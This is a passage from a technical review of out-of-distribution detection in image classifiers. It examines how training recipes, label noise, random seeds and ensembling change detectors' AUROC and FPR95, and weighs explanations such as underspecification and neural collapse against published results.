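| Shifting, rotating and scaling | 94.76% | 90.49 | 91.89 | 91.97 | 91.01 | 92.65 | 89.81 |

MixUp blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. It improved accuracy by almost six points over no augmentation, so its effect on detection is partly due to the better classifier. Blanking out rectangles in the training images is a fairer comparison because it gave nearly the same accuracy as MixUp. The energy score did 59 points worse with MixUp than with blanked-out rectangles, while Mahalanobis did 29 points better.

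With an AUROC of 29.08%, the energy score ranked a street number above a CIFAR-10 image about 71% of the time. MSP worked well on the very same network, and the relation between the scores given earlier explains how this can happen:

energy score = maximum logit − log(MSP)

On the MixUp network, the maximum logit hardly separated the two datasets (51.27%). The order of the energy scores therefore depended mostly on the second term, −log(MSP), which is larger when MSP is low. The street numbers tended to get higher energy scores largely because their MSP scores were correctly low.

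MixUp does not always do this much damage. On the MobileNets trained on CIFAR-100, the energy score reached 72.92% on SVHN with MixUp and 75.35% with no augmentation. But the ResNet result shows that an engineer could add MixUp, see accuracy improve and end up with a detector that tends to score unfamiliar images as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

### Fifty-six recipes for one architecture

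Krumpl and colleagues made the largest comparison, covering 56 networks. One used the original ResNet-50 recipe. Fifteen used adversarial training, which trains on images altered to cause mistakes, and 22 used other augmentations. Seven learned their features by contrastive or self-supervised methods, which compare images with one another, and ten used modern recipes designed for high accuracy. The last kept its spatial filters at random values.

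The OOD data were the usual near and far test sets for ImageNet, an "extreme" group (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. The researchers retuned the detectors' settings for each network, so a detector could not fail merely because its default settings suited the original recipe.

The table gives averages over all 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets for some of the recipes. The timm and TorchVision recipes come from the widely used software libraries of those names. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and blends their labels.

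| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 70.62% | 73.24% |
| Original | 76.19% | 89.07% | 42.05% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37% | 79.02% | 63.43% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% | 52.89% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% | 40.78% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% | 58.89% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% | 57.85% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% | 69.05% |
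| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% | 62.90% |

Detection improved with accuracy up to the accuracy of the original recipe, then tended to get worse. Krumpl and colleagues report a rank correlation between accuracy and detection of 0.38 up to that point, −0.08 beyond it and 0.04 overall, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. These correlations are weak because they pool thousands of results for individual detectors and datasets, which differ for many other reasons. Averaging AUROC for each network first gives correlations of about 0.76 up to the original recipe's accuracy and −0.58 from there on.

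Eight of the networks had accuracies between 77.37% and 77.69%, but their average AUROC ranged from 79.02% to 89.72%, so the decline does not mean that accuracy itself harms detection. The two timm recipes differed by 0.01 points in accuracy and nine points in AUROC. AugMix, which combines several altered versions of each image, was more accurate than the original recipe and slightly better for detection.

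Calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, differs between those two recipes but is not a reliable guide to detection either. The average mismatch was 8.71 points for A1 and 43.78 for A1h. Much of the A1h mismatch must be underconfidence, since a network that is right 80% of the time can be overconfident by at most 20 points on average. The contrastive network had a mismatch of only 6.53 points but detected almost as badly as A1h. Across all networks, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was just −0.17, mostly because of the adversarially trained ones.

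Krumpl and colleagues tested one network per recipe, so their results can't directly separate the effect of the recipe from that of the random seed. Four of the adversarial recipes help estimate the seed's effect, because they are nearly identical to ordinary training. One allows the images to change by zero, which makes it ordinary training, and the other three allow only tiny changes. These four networks and the original had average AUROCs between 88.37% and 89.07%. Chance therefore probably moves such an average by less than a point, which is small compared with the differences of ten points or more between recipes. The seed may matter much more for a single detector on a single dataset. For example, RankFeat's results on five equally accurate ImageNet networks varied greatly with the seed.

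### How much depends on the pairing

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. The method treats each result as a sum:

AUROC = overall average + network + detector + OOD category + interactions + residual

The network's term is the difference between its average result and the overall average, and the detector and OOD category have similar terms. An interaction is the part of a particular combination's result that these averages don't explain.

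| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Network and detector together | 21.05% |
| Residual | 10.62% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| All three together | 8.66% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Detector and OOD category together | 5.30% |
| Network and OOD category together | 3.39% |

The pairing of network and detector accounts for more variation than the network and the detector do separately (16.77%). For example, ReAct, which limits unusually high activations before computing an energy score, had a lower FPR95 than the maximum logit on the original network when iNaturalist's plants were the OOD data (16.75% against 30.62%). On the TorchVision 2 network, ReAct's FPR95 was higher (88.55% against 77.52%), so an engineer who chose between the two detectors by their results on the original network would pick the worse one.

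When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD datasets, on which most detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to about a third. The networks often differed most on the extreme and synthetic images, which should be easy to detect. This resembles the seed results on CIFAR, where detection of street numbers often varied more than that of photographs similar to CIFAR's.

The residual measures differences between OOD datasets in the same category, not chance variation in training, so any seed effect counts towards the shares of the network and its interactions, including the 21.05%. Residual variation alone would produce a share of about 7.4% for the three-way interaction, which makes the observed 8.66% less impressive than it seems. For the pairing of network and detector, it would produce only about 2.5%.

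### Specialists and generalists

SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors (5.15), but its results varied widely between training recipes. SCALE, ReAct and ASH all did best or nearly best on the original network, which researchers usually use to develop and test new detectors. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that these detectors specialise in the activation patterns that ordinary training produces.

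Gram and fDBD were steadier, losing an average of 1.74% and 2.17% respectively compared with their results on the original network. Gram uses several layers of the network, and fDBD uses the distance from an input's features to the classifier's decision boundaries. Gram's average rank was 6.54, so an engineer who doesn't know how a network was trained would lose little by choosing Gram over SCALE.

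A detector that is steady across training recipes can still vary across seeds. Gram was among the least steady detectors on the three CIFAR-10 networks of Zhang and colleagues. The contrast with Krumpl and colleagues' results may come partly from the code, since they deliberately chose a version of Gram that follows the original method more closely.

To find out why the specialists fail, they examined the features of four networks. The FPR95 values are for iNaturalist.

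| Recipe | Accuracy | Maximum logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

The feature vectors became shorter and less varied from the top of the table to the bottom, and the maximum logits of ID and OOD images overlapped more. In the TorchVision 2 network, the share of activations close to zero was more than a hundred times as high as in the original. ReAct works on the original network because activations vary more for OOD images than for ID images, and this difference changed as the features became more compressed.

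TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which tells the network to be slightly unsure even about clear images. A short calculation shows how label smoothing could have a systematic effect on the logits. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger gap between the correct logit and the others. With smoothing of strength α and K classes, the target probability is 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for every other class. The loss is then lowest when the gap equals

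log[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)]

For a thousand classes and α = 0.1, a common choice, this gap is about 9.1. A larger gap increases the loss, so training limits the high logits that would otherwise distinguish familiar images. This affects every seed in the same way, unlike the initial weights, whose effect varies by seed. It is only one possible contribution, and we can't tell from these four networks how much each part of the recipe matters.

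### Wrong labels in the training data

Dataset builders decide how much to spend on labelling, and cheap labels contain mistakes. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained 396 classifiers to see how these mistakes affect out-of-distribution detection. They used three architectures, 22 sets of labels, three seeds and two checkpoints per run, and applied 20 detectors to each network. Some wrong labels came from real annotators, and the researchers generated others at random.

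When about 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%. The drop varied by detector. The best MSP result across networks fell from 91.34% with clean labels to 85.19% with real annotators' mistakes, while the best nearest-neighbour result fell only from 93.63% to 90.07%.

At the same error rate, real and random labeling mistakes led to similar accuracy, but most detectors did worse when the mistakes were random. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that real mistakes concentrate on confusing images and classes, so the network can learn to be less confident on those and stay confident on the rest. Random mistakes lower its confidence on all familiar images, which brings their scores closer to those of unfamiliar images.

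### Does higher accuracy predict better detection?

Several studies have found that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite two of them. Vaze and colleagues (2022) found a strong correlation between accuracy and the ability to recognise unknown classes, and Galil and colleagues (2023) found a similar trend for MSP across a large variety of pretrained networks. These results suggested that improving a classifier would also improve detection, without separate work on the detector.

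There is a good reason to expect some correlation. AUROC averages over ID inputs, so one can split it exactly into a part for the inputs that the network classifies correctly and a part for its mistakes. With accuracy a:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct vs OOD) + (1 − a) · AUROC(incorrect vs OOD)

A network often assigns low confidence to the images it misclassifies, so MSP separates them poorly from OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the median AUROC of MSP on misclassified images was about 50%, no better than guessing. If the AUROC on correctly classified images were 90%, raising a classifier's accuracy from 60% to 95% would raise its overall AUROC from 74% to 88%, even if detection on each kind of image stayed the same.

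The correlation between accuracy and detection should therefore be strongest for detectors that do badly on misclassified images, and it was. MSP had the highest correlation, and detectors that use earlier layers generally had weaker ones. On misclassified images alone, accuracy had little or no correlation with detection for any of the 20 detectors.

The same formula shows why higher accuracy helps little among good classifiers. Across the networks of Krumpl and colleagues, MSP had an average AUROC of 90.72% on correctly classified images and 67.70% on misclassified ones. Raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would then add only about 1.2 points to MSP's AUROC, about 0.3 points to nearest neighbour's (89.13% and 83.96%), and practically nothing to Gram's (89.67% and 89.66%). A recipe that compresses the features or limits the logits can easily lower AUROC by more than these gains.

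Much of the disagreement between studies about whether more accurate classifiers detect better comes from which networks they compared. Label noise and strong adversarial training produce classifiers that make many mistakes, and among these the more accurate network usually detects better. Modern recipes differ by only a few points of accuracy but change the logits and features a great deal, so the more accurate network may not detect better. The augmentation results of Szyc and colleagues show both patterns. Without the MixUp network, their ResNets ranged from 83.64% to 94.76% accuracy and ranked in the same order for accuracy and for energy-score detection of CIFAR-100 images. The MixUp network ranked third in accuracy and last in detection.

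Another difference, according to Krumpl and colleagues, is that Vaze, Galil and their colleagues compared many architectures but only a few detectors, mainly MSP. A larger network may be more accurate and also have better features for detection, which would make accuracy correlate with detection performance even if a more accurate training recipe for the same network did not improve detection. Wang and colleagues (2024) later reported a negative correlation on large datasets, but they examined a narrow set of networks trained with the help of OOD examples and so missed the rise in detection performance at lower accuracies.

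There was also an exception among the less accurate networks. One ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet pictures repainted in artistic styles and classified 60.22% of ordinary test images correctly. Its average AUROC was 84.65%, ten points higher than that of the TorchVision 2 network, which had 80.92% accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. The nearest neighbour and Gram detectors again did comparatively well, while those that reshape activations did much worse.

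## Why detection can move while accuracy stays put

A test of accuracy only involves familiar inputs, and it only checks which logit is largest. A detection score also depends on what the network does with inputs that training never touched. A classifier with two weights is enough to show the consequences exactly:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

It predicts class +1 if f is positive and class −1 if f is negative. The detection score is |f|, because a larger value means a more confident prediction. The training data are two points, (1, 0) with label y = +1 and (−1, 0) with label y = −1. For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f)), the gradient for w₂ is

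∂L/∂w₂ = −y·x₂ / (1 + exp(y·f))

Since x₂ is zero at both points, the gradient with respect to w₂ is zero at every step. Training raises w₁ and leaves w₂ at its random initial value.

Suppose training stops at w₁ = 5, so both ID points score 5. An OOD input at (0, 10) scores 1 if the seed set w₂ to 0.1, and 9 if it set w₂ to 0.9. AUROC is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. Both classifiers have 100% accuracy and identical training loss, so no measurement on ID data can distinguish them. If the initial values of w₂ are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, detection fails for 32% of seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it practically never fails.

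The seed matters less for an OOD input that lies closer to the training data. The point (0.5, 1) scores 2.6 with one seed and 3.4 with the other, both well below 5. This is consistent with the results from Szyc and colleagues' ResNets, where logit-based scores varied less for CIFAR-100 photographs than for street numbers.

Detection also depends on when training stops. Without regularisation, w₁ keeps growing slowly long after accuracy has reached 100%. For w₂ = 0.9, detection switches from entirely wrong to perfect when w₁ passes 9, and w₁ takes more than 50 times as long to reach 9 as to reach 5.

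### What weight decay changes

Weight decay is a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate γ and decay strength β, the second weight after t steps is

w₂(t) = w₂(0) · (1 − γβ)ᵗ

With γ = 0.1 and β = 0.0005, ordinary settings for CIFAR networks, 40,000 steps at a constant learning rate reduce w₂ from 0.9 to 0.12. The first weight settles at about 5.8 because the loss pushes it back up. The OOD input at (0, 10) then scores 1.2, and the classifier from the unlucky seed detects it as well as the one from the lucky seed.

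In this example, weight decay removes the variation between seeds but not every detection error. An OOD input at (10, 0) scores about 58 with every seed, ten times as high as the training data, so the detector consistently mistakes it for in-distribution.

Real networks vary between seeds even with weight decay. Fang and colleagues, for example, used a decay strength of 0.0001 for their CIFAR-10 networks. One possible reason is that weight decay no longer settles everything once a network has more than one layer. Let each input pass through two weights in a row:

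f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

Let the training points be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so that either input alone is enough to classify them. Let v₁ = a₁b₁ and v₂ = a₂b₂. The training points' scores depend only on the sum v₁ + v₂. The smallest decay penalty for a given v₁ and v₂ is proportional to |v₁| + |v₂|, so every way of splitting the same sum into two positive parts gives the same smallest penalty.

The seed then determines how the total is divided between v₁ and v₂. Gradient descent multiplies a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ by the same factor at each step, which preserves their ratio, and v₁/v₂ ends up at the square of that ratio. If the two sums start at 0.3 and 0.1, v₁ gets 90% of the total. If both start at 0.1, each gets half. The two networks have the same accuracy, loss and decay penalty, but an OOD input at (2, −2) scores 2·|v₁ − v₂|, which is 1.6 times the training points' score in the first network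 and zero in the second.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other data. OOD detection is especially vulnerable because it is measured partly on data from outside the training distribution.

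In a real network, the equivalent of w₂ is easiest to find in the last layer. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 turns 512 features into ten logits, so at least 502 directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. Training influences these directions only indirectly, through the earlier layers, but a feature-based detector uses all of them.

Like w₂, the sum of the last layer's ten weight vectors stays at its initial value under plain gradient descent, because the cross-entropy gradients for the ten logits always sum to zero. Weight decay, if used, shrinks the sum. For given features, this sum determines the average logit, which affects the maximum logit and the energy score but not MSP. The effect is probably small, because with a common initialisation the random part of the average logit is only about 1% of the length of the feature vector.

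Underspecification explains why detection is free to vary, but not why accuracy is so steady. Individual predictions are much less steady, since the equally accurate networks of Summers and Dinneen disagreed on 10.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. An image that a network gets right with probability p changes between right and wrong across two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), and contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. If the 10,000 test images changed independently, accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most

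√(0.107 / 2) / √10,000 ≈ 0.23 percentage points

That is almost exactly the spread that Summers and Dinneen measured. Accuracy stays put because thousands of unrelated changes cancel out.

AUROC is an average over images as well. If the contributions of 10,000 OOD images changed independently from seed to seed, its standard deviation would stay below half a point, the same limit as for a random draw of images. Szyc and colleagues used that many OOD images, yet even MSP, the steadiest detector on their ResNets, had more than twice that standard deviation on SVHN. Many of the scores must therefore have moved together. For n quantities with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

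σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

and the first term doesn't shrink however many images there are.

Street numbers look much alike, so a change in the network that raises one street number's score probably raises most of the others too. The photographs in CIFAR-100 are more varied, so more of the changes in their scores should cancel out. Similarity between images can't be the full explanation, because handwritten digits also look alike, yet on the benchmark's CIFAR-100 networks the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC varied far less on handwritten digits (MNIST) than on street numbers (SVHN).

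### The loss landscape on unfamiliar data

Fang and colleagues describe the same freedom geometrically. A loss landscape is a plot of the loss against the network's weights, usually over a plane, because millions of dimensions can't be drawn. They trained three networks with different seeds on ID data and plotted the loss around each. All three networks were in low-loss regions on ID training and test data, but on OOD data the landscapes around them differed greatly, and some networks had much higher loss than others. They predicted from this that detection would vary between seeds, and their experiments confirmed it.

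It is hard to say what the height of the OOD landscape means. A loss requires a correct label, and a street number has none among the CIFAR-10 classes. The main text doesn't specify which labels the plots use. If each OOD image received every class as its label in turn, the average loss would be

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (average logit)

which is the energy score minus the average logit. A plot of this loss would show that a score similar to energy differs between seeds, which is the fact that needs explaining.

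The features of 48 checkpoints from each of three training runs also formed three separate groups, one for each run. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reordering a network's features, along with the weights that use them, would put the network in a different group without changing any output or any distance between inputs.

A more informative test compared independently trained networks with random neighbours of a single trained network. Averaging outputs improved detection more for the independent networks than for the neighbours, so the independent networks probably differ in ways that the neighbours don't. The landscape account is best read as a description of underspecification. It predicts that the choice of seed will affect detection, but not by how much or for which detector.

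### Density models and decision boundaries

Szyc and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which draws on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A classifier is discriminative, so it only has to separate the classes. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector is closer to a generative model, because it has to describe where the features of the known classes lie. They argue that the decision boundaries stay stable when the classifier is retrained, but the descriptions don't, because they rely on few examples in a high-dimensional space.

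The shortage of data is real. Suppose the features of one class had a true variance of 1 in each of 2,048 directions, and someone estimated their covariance matrix from 5,000 images. Random matrix theory gives the range of variances that the estimate would contain:

(1 − √(2048/5000))² to (1 + √(2048/5000))², or about 0.13 to 2.7

A Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so it would give some directions 20 times as much weight as others for no good reason. If all ten classes share one covariance matrix, it is estimated from 50,000 images, and the variances range only from 0.64 to 1.45.

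Every seed uses the same 50,000 images, so a poor estimate can lower AUROC in every run without making it differ much between runs. If scarce data were the main cause of the differences, the feature-based detectors should vary most when the training images change. But in the data-split experiment with MobileNets and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, all three logit-based detectors varied more than any of the four feature-based ones.

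The ResNet seed experiment fits the explanation well, since all four feature-based detectors varied several times as much as the logit-based ones. The BERT experiment doesn't fit, because MSP's standard deviation was more than four times that of Mahalanobis. If the two detectors were equally variable and their results Gaussian, eight runs would produce such a large difference far less than 1% of the time. Szyc and colleagues nevertheless describe the conclusions from BERT as the same as those from the image networks.

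Part of the explanation might still hold for BERT. Its standard version has 768 features, and the news dataset has 30,000 training articles per class, so a density model has much more data per dimension than on CIFAR-10. That could be why Mahalanobis was steady, but it can't explain the unsteadiness of MSP, which uses no density model.

RankFeat also fits this explanation poorly. Across the ImageNet networks of Fang and colleagues, it varied more than any other detector on most of the OOD sets. It uses features, but its final score is an energy score computed from altered features, and it doesn't model where the training features lie. The premise that boundaries stay stable is also doubtful. Equally accurate networks disagree on many images, which means the boundaries move even though the number of errors stays stable.

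### Features shared by familiar and unfamiliar data

Cheng and colleagues try to explain why detection gets worse during training while test error is still falling. They argue that a large network begins to memorise if it keeps training after its training error nears zero. As it memorises, it learns many weak features that also occur in other datasets, which makes its ID and OOD outputs overlap.

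They support this with a theorem about a simple model. Each input has one special feature, x₁, and d common features. An ID input has a label y of +1 or −1, and its features are Gaussian with variance σ². The special feature has mean y, and each common feature has mean yη, where η is small. An OOD input has the same distribution except that the mean of its special feature is zero. The best classifier for the ID data is

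f(x) = x₁ + η · (x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

and the detector accepts an input if |f| exceeds a threshold λ. With σ = 1, adding up the Gaussians gives the share of ID inputs that the classifier labels wrongly and the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts:

classification error = Φ(−√(1 + dη²))

false acceptance = Φ( (dη² − λ) / √(1 + dη²) ) + Φ( (−dη² − λ) / √(1 + dη²) )

As d grows, the error falls slowly and false acceptance rises steeply, as the paper reports. But the paper holds the threshold λ fixed. Adding common features makes |f| larger for every input, ID and OOD alike, so a fixed threshold accepts more of both. FPR95 requires a new threshold for each d.

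AUROC has an exact formula in this model. An ID output A outranks an OOD output B when A − B and A + B have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, because A and B have equal variance, so

AUROC = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

with p = Φ( 1 / √(2 + 2dη²) ) and q = Φ( (1 + 2dη²) / √(2 + 2dη²) ). The table uses the paper's own example values, σ = 1 and η = 0.01.

| Common features d | Accuracy | ID accepted at λ = 1 | OOD accepted at λ = 1 | FPR95 | AUROC |
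|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 52% | 32% | 91.8% | 63.5% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 78% | 58% | 89.5% | 66.6% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 98% | 96% | 89.3% | 61.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.9% | 52.8% |

As the number of common features grows from 10,000 to 50,000, false acceptance at the fixed threshold rises from 58% to 96%. With the threshold reset, it stays at about 89%. The steep rise therefore comes from the fixed threshold and is not evidence that the detector has become worse at telling the two kinds of input apart.

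A weaker form of the argument still holds. Over the same range, AUROC falls by about five points while accuracy rises by seven. AUROC also rises before it falls, peaking near 8,000 common features. Cheng and colleagues observed the same pattern in real networks. As they widened a WideResNet-28, its test accuracy rose steadily, while AUROC rose and then fell. Width isn't the same as the number of common features, so this agreement is only suggestive.

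Their second theorem also holds up better than the first. It concerns LASSO, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights. In this model, LASSO subtracts a constant c from every weight, stopping at zero. (Their derivation leaves the class means out of the features' second moments, but including them only rescales c.) With 50,000 common features and c = 0.008, the special feature keeps a weight of 0.992, while the weight of each common feature drops from 0.01 to 0.002. AUROC then rises from 61.3% to 72.8%, FPR95 falls from 89.3% to 83.2% with the threshold reset, and accuracy drops from 99.3% to 96.6%. Relying on common features can therefore harm detection in this model, though by less than the first theorem implies.

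The model doesn't include random seed or training time as variables. It can explain a steady decline if longer training adds common features, but it doesn't explain why two equally long runs would differ.

### Neural collapse

A network's features keep changing after it has learned to label every training image correctly. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues named the end point of this change neural collapse. The features of each class gather around their average, and the class averages become equal in length and separated by equal angles. Complete collapse requires training well beyond zero training error (*MahaVar*, 2026), but the trend is visible earlier.

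The networks in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) reached zero training error at about epoch 40, but how close their features came to collapse after that depended on the strength of weight decay. Two networks can therefore both have perfect training accuracy and still have differently shaped features.

An example shows how this could affect the Mahalanobis detector. If an OOD input deviates by 0.1 from the class average in a direction where the training features have a standard deviation of 0.02, the deviation adds 25 to the squared distance. If further training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, the same deviation adds 100. Neither value affects accuracy. Shrinking all directions equally would leave AUROC unchanged, so only uneven collapse can change it.

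Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps or harms detection. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, associate it with better detection. When they scaled feature vectors to length one during training, collapse came earlier and the worst result among several randomly initialised networks improved substantially, though they don't claim that collapse is the only mechanism. *NECO* (2023) reports that OOD features become closer to perpendicular to ID features as training advances. That alone would predict that detection improves during training, but Cheng and colleagues saw AUROC fall in the middle of training.

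In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger neural collapse detected OOD inputs better, with a correlation of 0.77. But the layers also differ in depth and many other ways, so this comparison within one network can't establish that a seed or checkpoint with stronger neural collapse would detect OOD inputs better.

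The main counterevidence is Ray (2026), *Don't Collapse Your Features*. Adding CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls features towards their class average, improved accuracy but lowered average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance that a Mahalanobis detector relies on. However, Mahalanobis results often vary by that much between seeds, and the main models used only one. The detector also included a small network trained partly on SVHN images, so the result may not apply to an ordinary post-hoc detector.

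Some of the disagreement may come from treating the direction and the length of a feature vector as one thing. A logit, apart from its bias, is a product:

zⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ · ‖h(x)‖ · cos(angle between wⱼ and h(x))

The maximum logit and the energy score therefore depend on the length ‖h(x)‖, which tends to be larger for familiar images. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, show that cross-entropy reaches its minimum when all features have the same length. As a network approaches that minimum, length becomes less informative about the individual image. In their measurements, feature lengths became more uniform during ordinary training and more varied when they normalised the features.

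Collapse could therefore help detection by clustering the directions of feature vectors more tightly, and harm it by making their lengths more equal. This would also explain a contradiction in the literature. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues for the view that features close to collapse harm detection, although their 2022 abstract associates collapse with better detection. The detector proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) combines a feature vector's alignment with its length.

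Equal lengths can't explain all of the instability, because the cosine version of the local outlier factor doesn't use length and was still unstable on the ResNets of Szyc and colleagues. Complete collapse doesn't determine detection either. It gives the ID features of every seed the same arrangement, apart from rotation and scale, but doesn't determine where each network places OOD inputs.

### Which explanation predicts which observation

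The explanations don't compete for the same facts. Underspecification concerns differences between runs, while common features and neural collapse concern changes within a run.

| Explanation | Observations it predicts | Observations it does not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification, including the loss-landscape account | Equally accurate seeds detect differently; logit-based scores on the ResNets vary more for street numbers than for similar photographs | Which detector varies most; the decline during training |
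| Unstable density models | Feature-based detectors vary most on the CIFAR-10 ResNets | MSP varies most on BERT; nearest neighbour is stable on the dog-breed networks |
| Common features | AUROC falls while test accuracy rises, during training and in wider networks | Differences between seeds |
| Neural collapse | Detection changes after training error reaches zero | Whether it improves or worsens |
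| Equal feature lengths | Maximum logit and energy get worse late in training | Detectors that ignore length also vary |

None of them predicts the sharp fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints at the end of training, when the learning rate is very low. In the two-weight example, w₂ doesn't move at all after initialisation. If the training points had a small random x₂ of about 0.1, w₂ would move, but only slightly. At w₁ = 5, with a learning rate of 0.1, 400 single-example steps would typically change w₂ by about 0.001 and the score of the OOD input at (0, 10) by about 0.01. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to the narrow optimum in their perturbation plots. The narrow optimum describes how sensitive detection is to the weights, but the cause of that sensitivity is still unknown.

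## Methods that make detection less sensitive

A method can make OOD detection more dependable by raising the average AUROC over many training runs, making AUROC vary less between runs, or making it vary less between epochs within a run. None of these improvements guarantees the others, though papers often present them as one. If a method adds three points of AUROC to every run, the average rises but the spread between runs stays the same. If it makes AUROC vary less between epochs, the choice of checkpoint matters less, but two runs can still settle at very different levels.

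A rough model shows why. Let y be the AUROC of one network at one checkpoint:

y = μ + a + b + c

Here μ is the overall average, a depends on the seed, b on the checkpoint, and c on any random choices within the detector. If a, b and c are independent, their variances add up:

Var(y) = σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_c²

Averaging reduces only the variance from whatever is averaged, so averaging n checkpoints from one run shrinks σ_b² to about σ_b²/n at best and leaves σ_a² unchanged. In practice, methods average logits or weights rather than AUROC, so they can also change μ.

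### Ensembles

An ensemble averages over seeds. Fang and colleagues train several networks separately, average their outputs for each input, and apply the detector once to the result:

g(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ gᵢ(x)

For a logit-based detector, gᵢ(x) is the list of logits from network i. For a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector, it is the list of features, and the features of the reference data must be averaged in the same way.

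In the two-weight classifier from the previous section, detection failed for 32% of seeds when the unused weight w₂ had a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the logits of four such classifiers is the same as averaging their weights, which halves the standard deviation of w₂ and reduces the failure rate to 4.6%. Averaging doesn't help with an OOD input at (10, 0), because it scores ten times as high as the training data in all four classifiers.

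Fang and colleagues tested this on their five ImageNet DenseNets. For each ensemble size, they drew networks at random from the five and repeated the draw three times. The table gives FPR95 on iNaturalist.

| Detector | One network | Four networks averaged | A quarter of the one-network standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.38 ± 1.87 | 53.42 ± 0.49 | 0.47 |
| ODIN | 53.33 ± 3.14 | 48.37 ± 0.28 | 0.79 |
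| Energy | 55.30 ± 3.42 | 49.23 ± 0.97 | 0.86 |
| GradNorm | 71.53 ± 3.96 | 67.22 ± 1.64 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.04 ± 2.12 | 81.49 ± 2.78 | 0.53 |
| RankFeat | 63.06 ± 13.98 | 40.92 ± 5.41 | 3.50 |

Ensembling clearly improved the averages. For every detector except GradNorm, the four-network ensembles did better on average than the best of the five single networks, so the gain doesn't come only from diluting the effect of a bad network.

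The smaller spread is much less convincing, because the ensembles share members. There are five ways to choose four networks from five, and any two of these choices have three networks in common. If four of the five published FPR95 values were simply averaged, without ensembling, leaving out network i would give (T − xᵢ)/4, where T is the sum of all five values. The standard deviation across the five averages would therefore be exactly a quarter of the original. Averaging the values from four entirely new networks each time would give half the original.

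The last column of the table shows that quarter. The standard deviations for MSP and energy are close to it, so the overlap alone would produce most of their apparent gain in stability. RankFeat's standard deviation of 5.41 points is larger than the overlap predicts. If doubling it corrects for the shared members, the standard deviation for independent ensembles would be about 11 points, not far below the 14 for single networks. This correction is crude, and three draws are too few for a precise estimate. Fang and colleagues list two sets of draws for ensembles of three, and RankFeat's standard deviation on textures was 0.51 points in one and 1.85 in the other.

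Ensembling increased the spread of FPR95 for Mahalanobis on three of the four OOD datasets. With pairs drawn from the three transformers, the spread grew on all four, from 3.54 to 9.02 points on textures, although Fang and colleagues write that ensembling always reduced the variance in this setting. This may be because averaging features is less natural than averaging logits. Each logit position stands for the same class in every network, but features at the same position in different networks are unrelated.

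The paper also includes a proposition in favour of ensembles, but it concerns accuracy. It assumes two Gaussian classes and a shifted version of the same two classes, and compares the accuracy of linear classifiers on both:

G = | Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ID data) |

where α and γ describe how the shift rescales the class means and the standard deviation. The ensemble's gap G is at most the average gap of its members. In OOD detection the unfamiliar inputs have no correct class, so the proposition implies nothing about AUROC, FPR95 or their spread.

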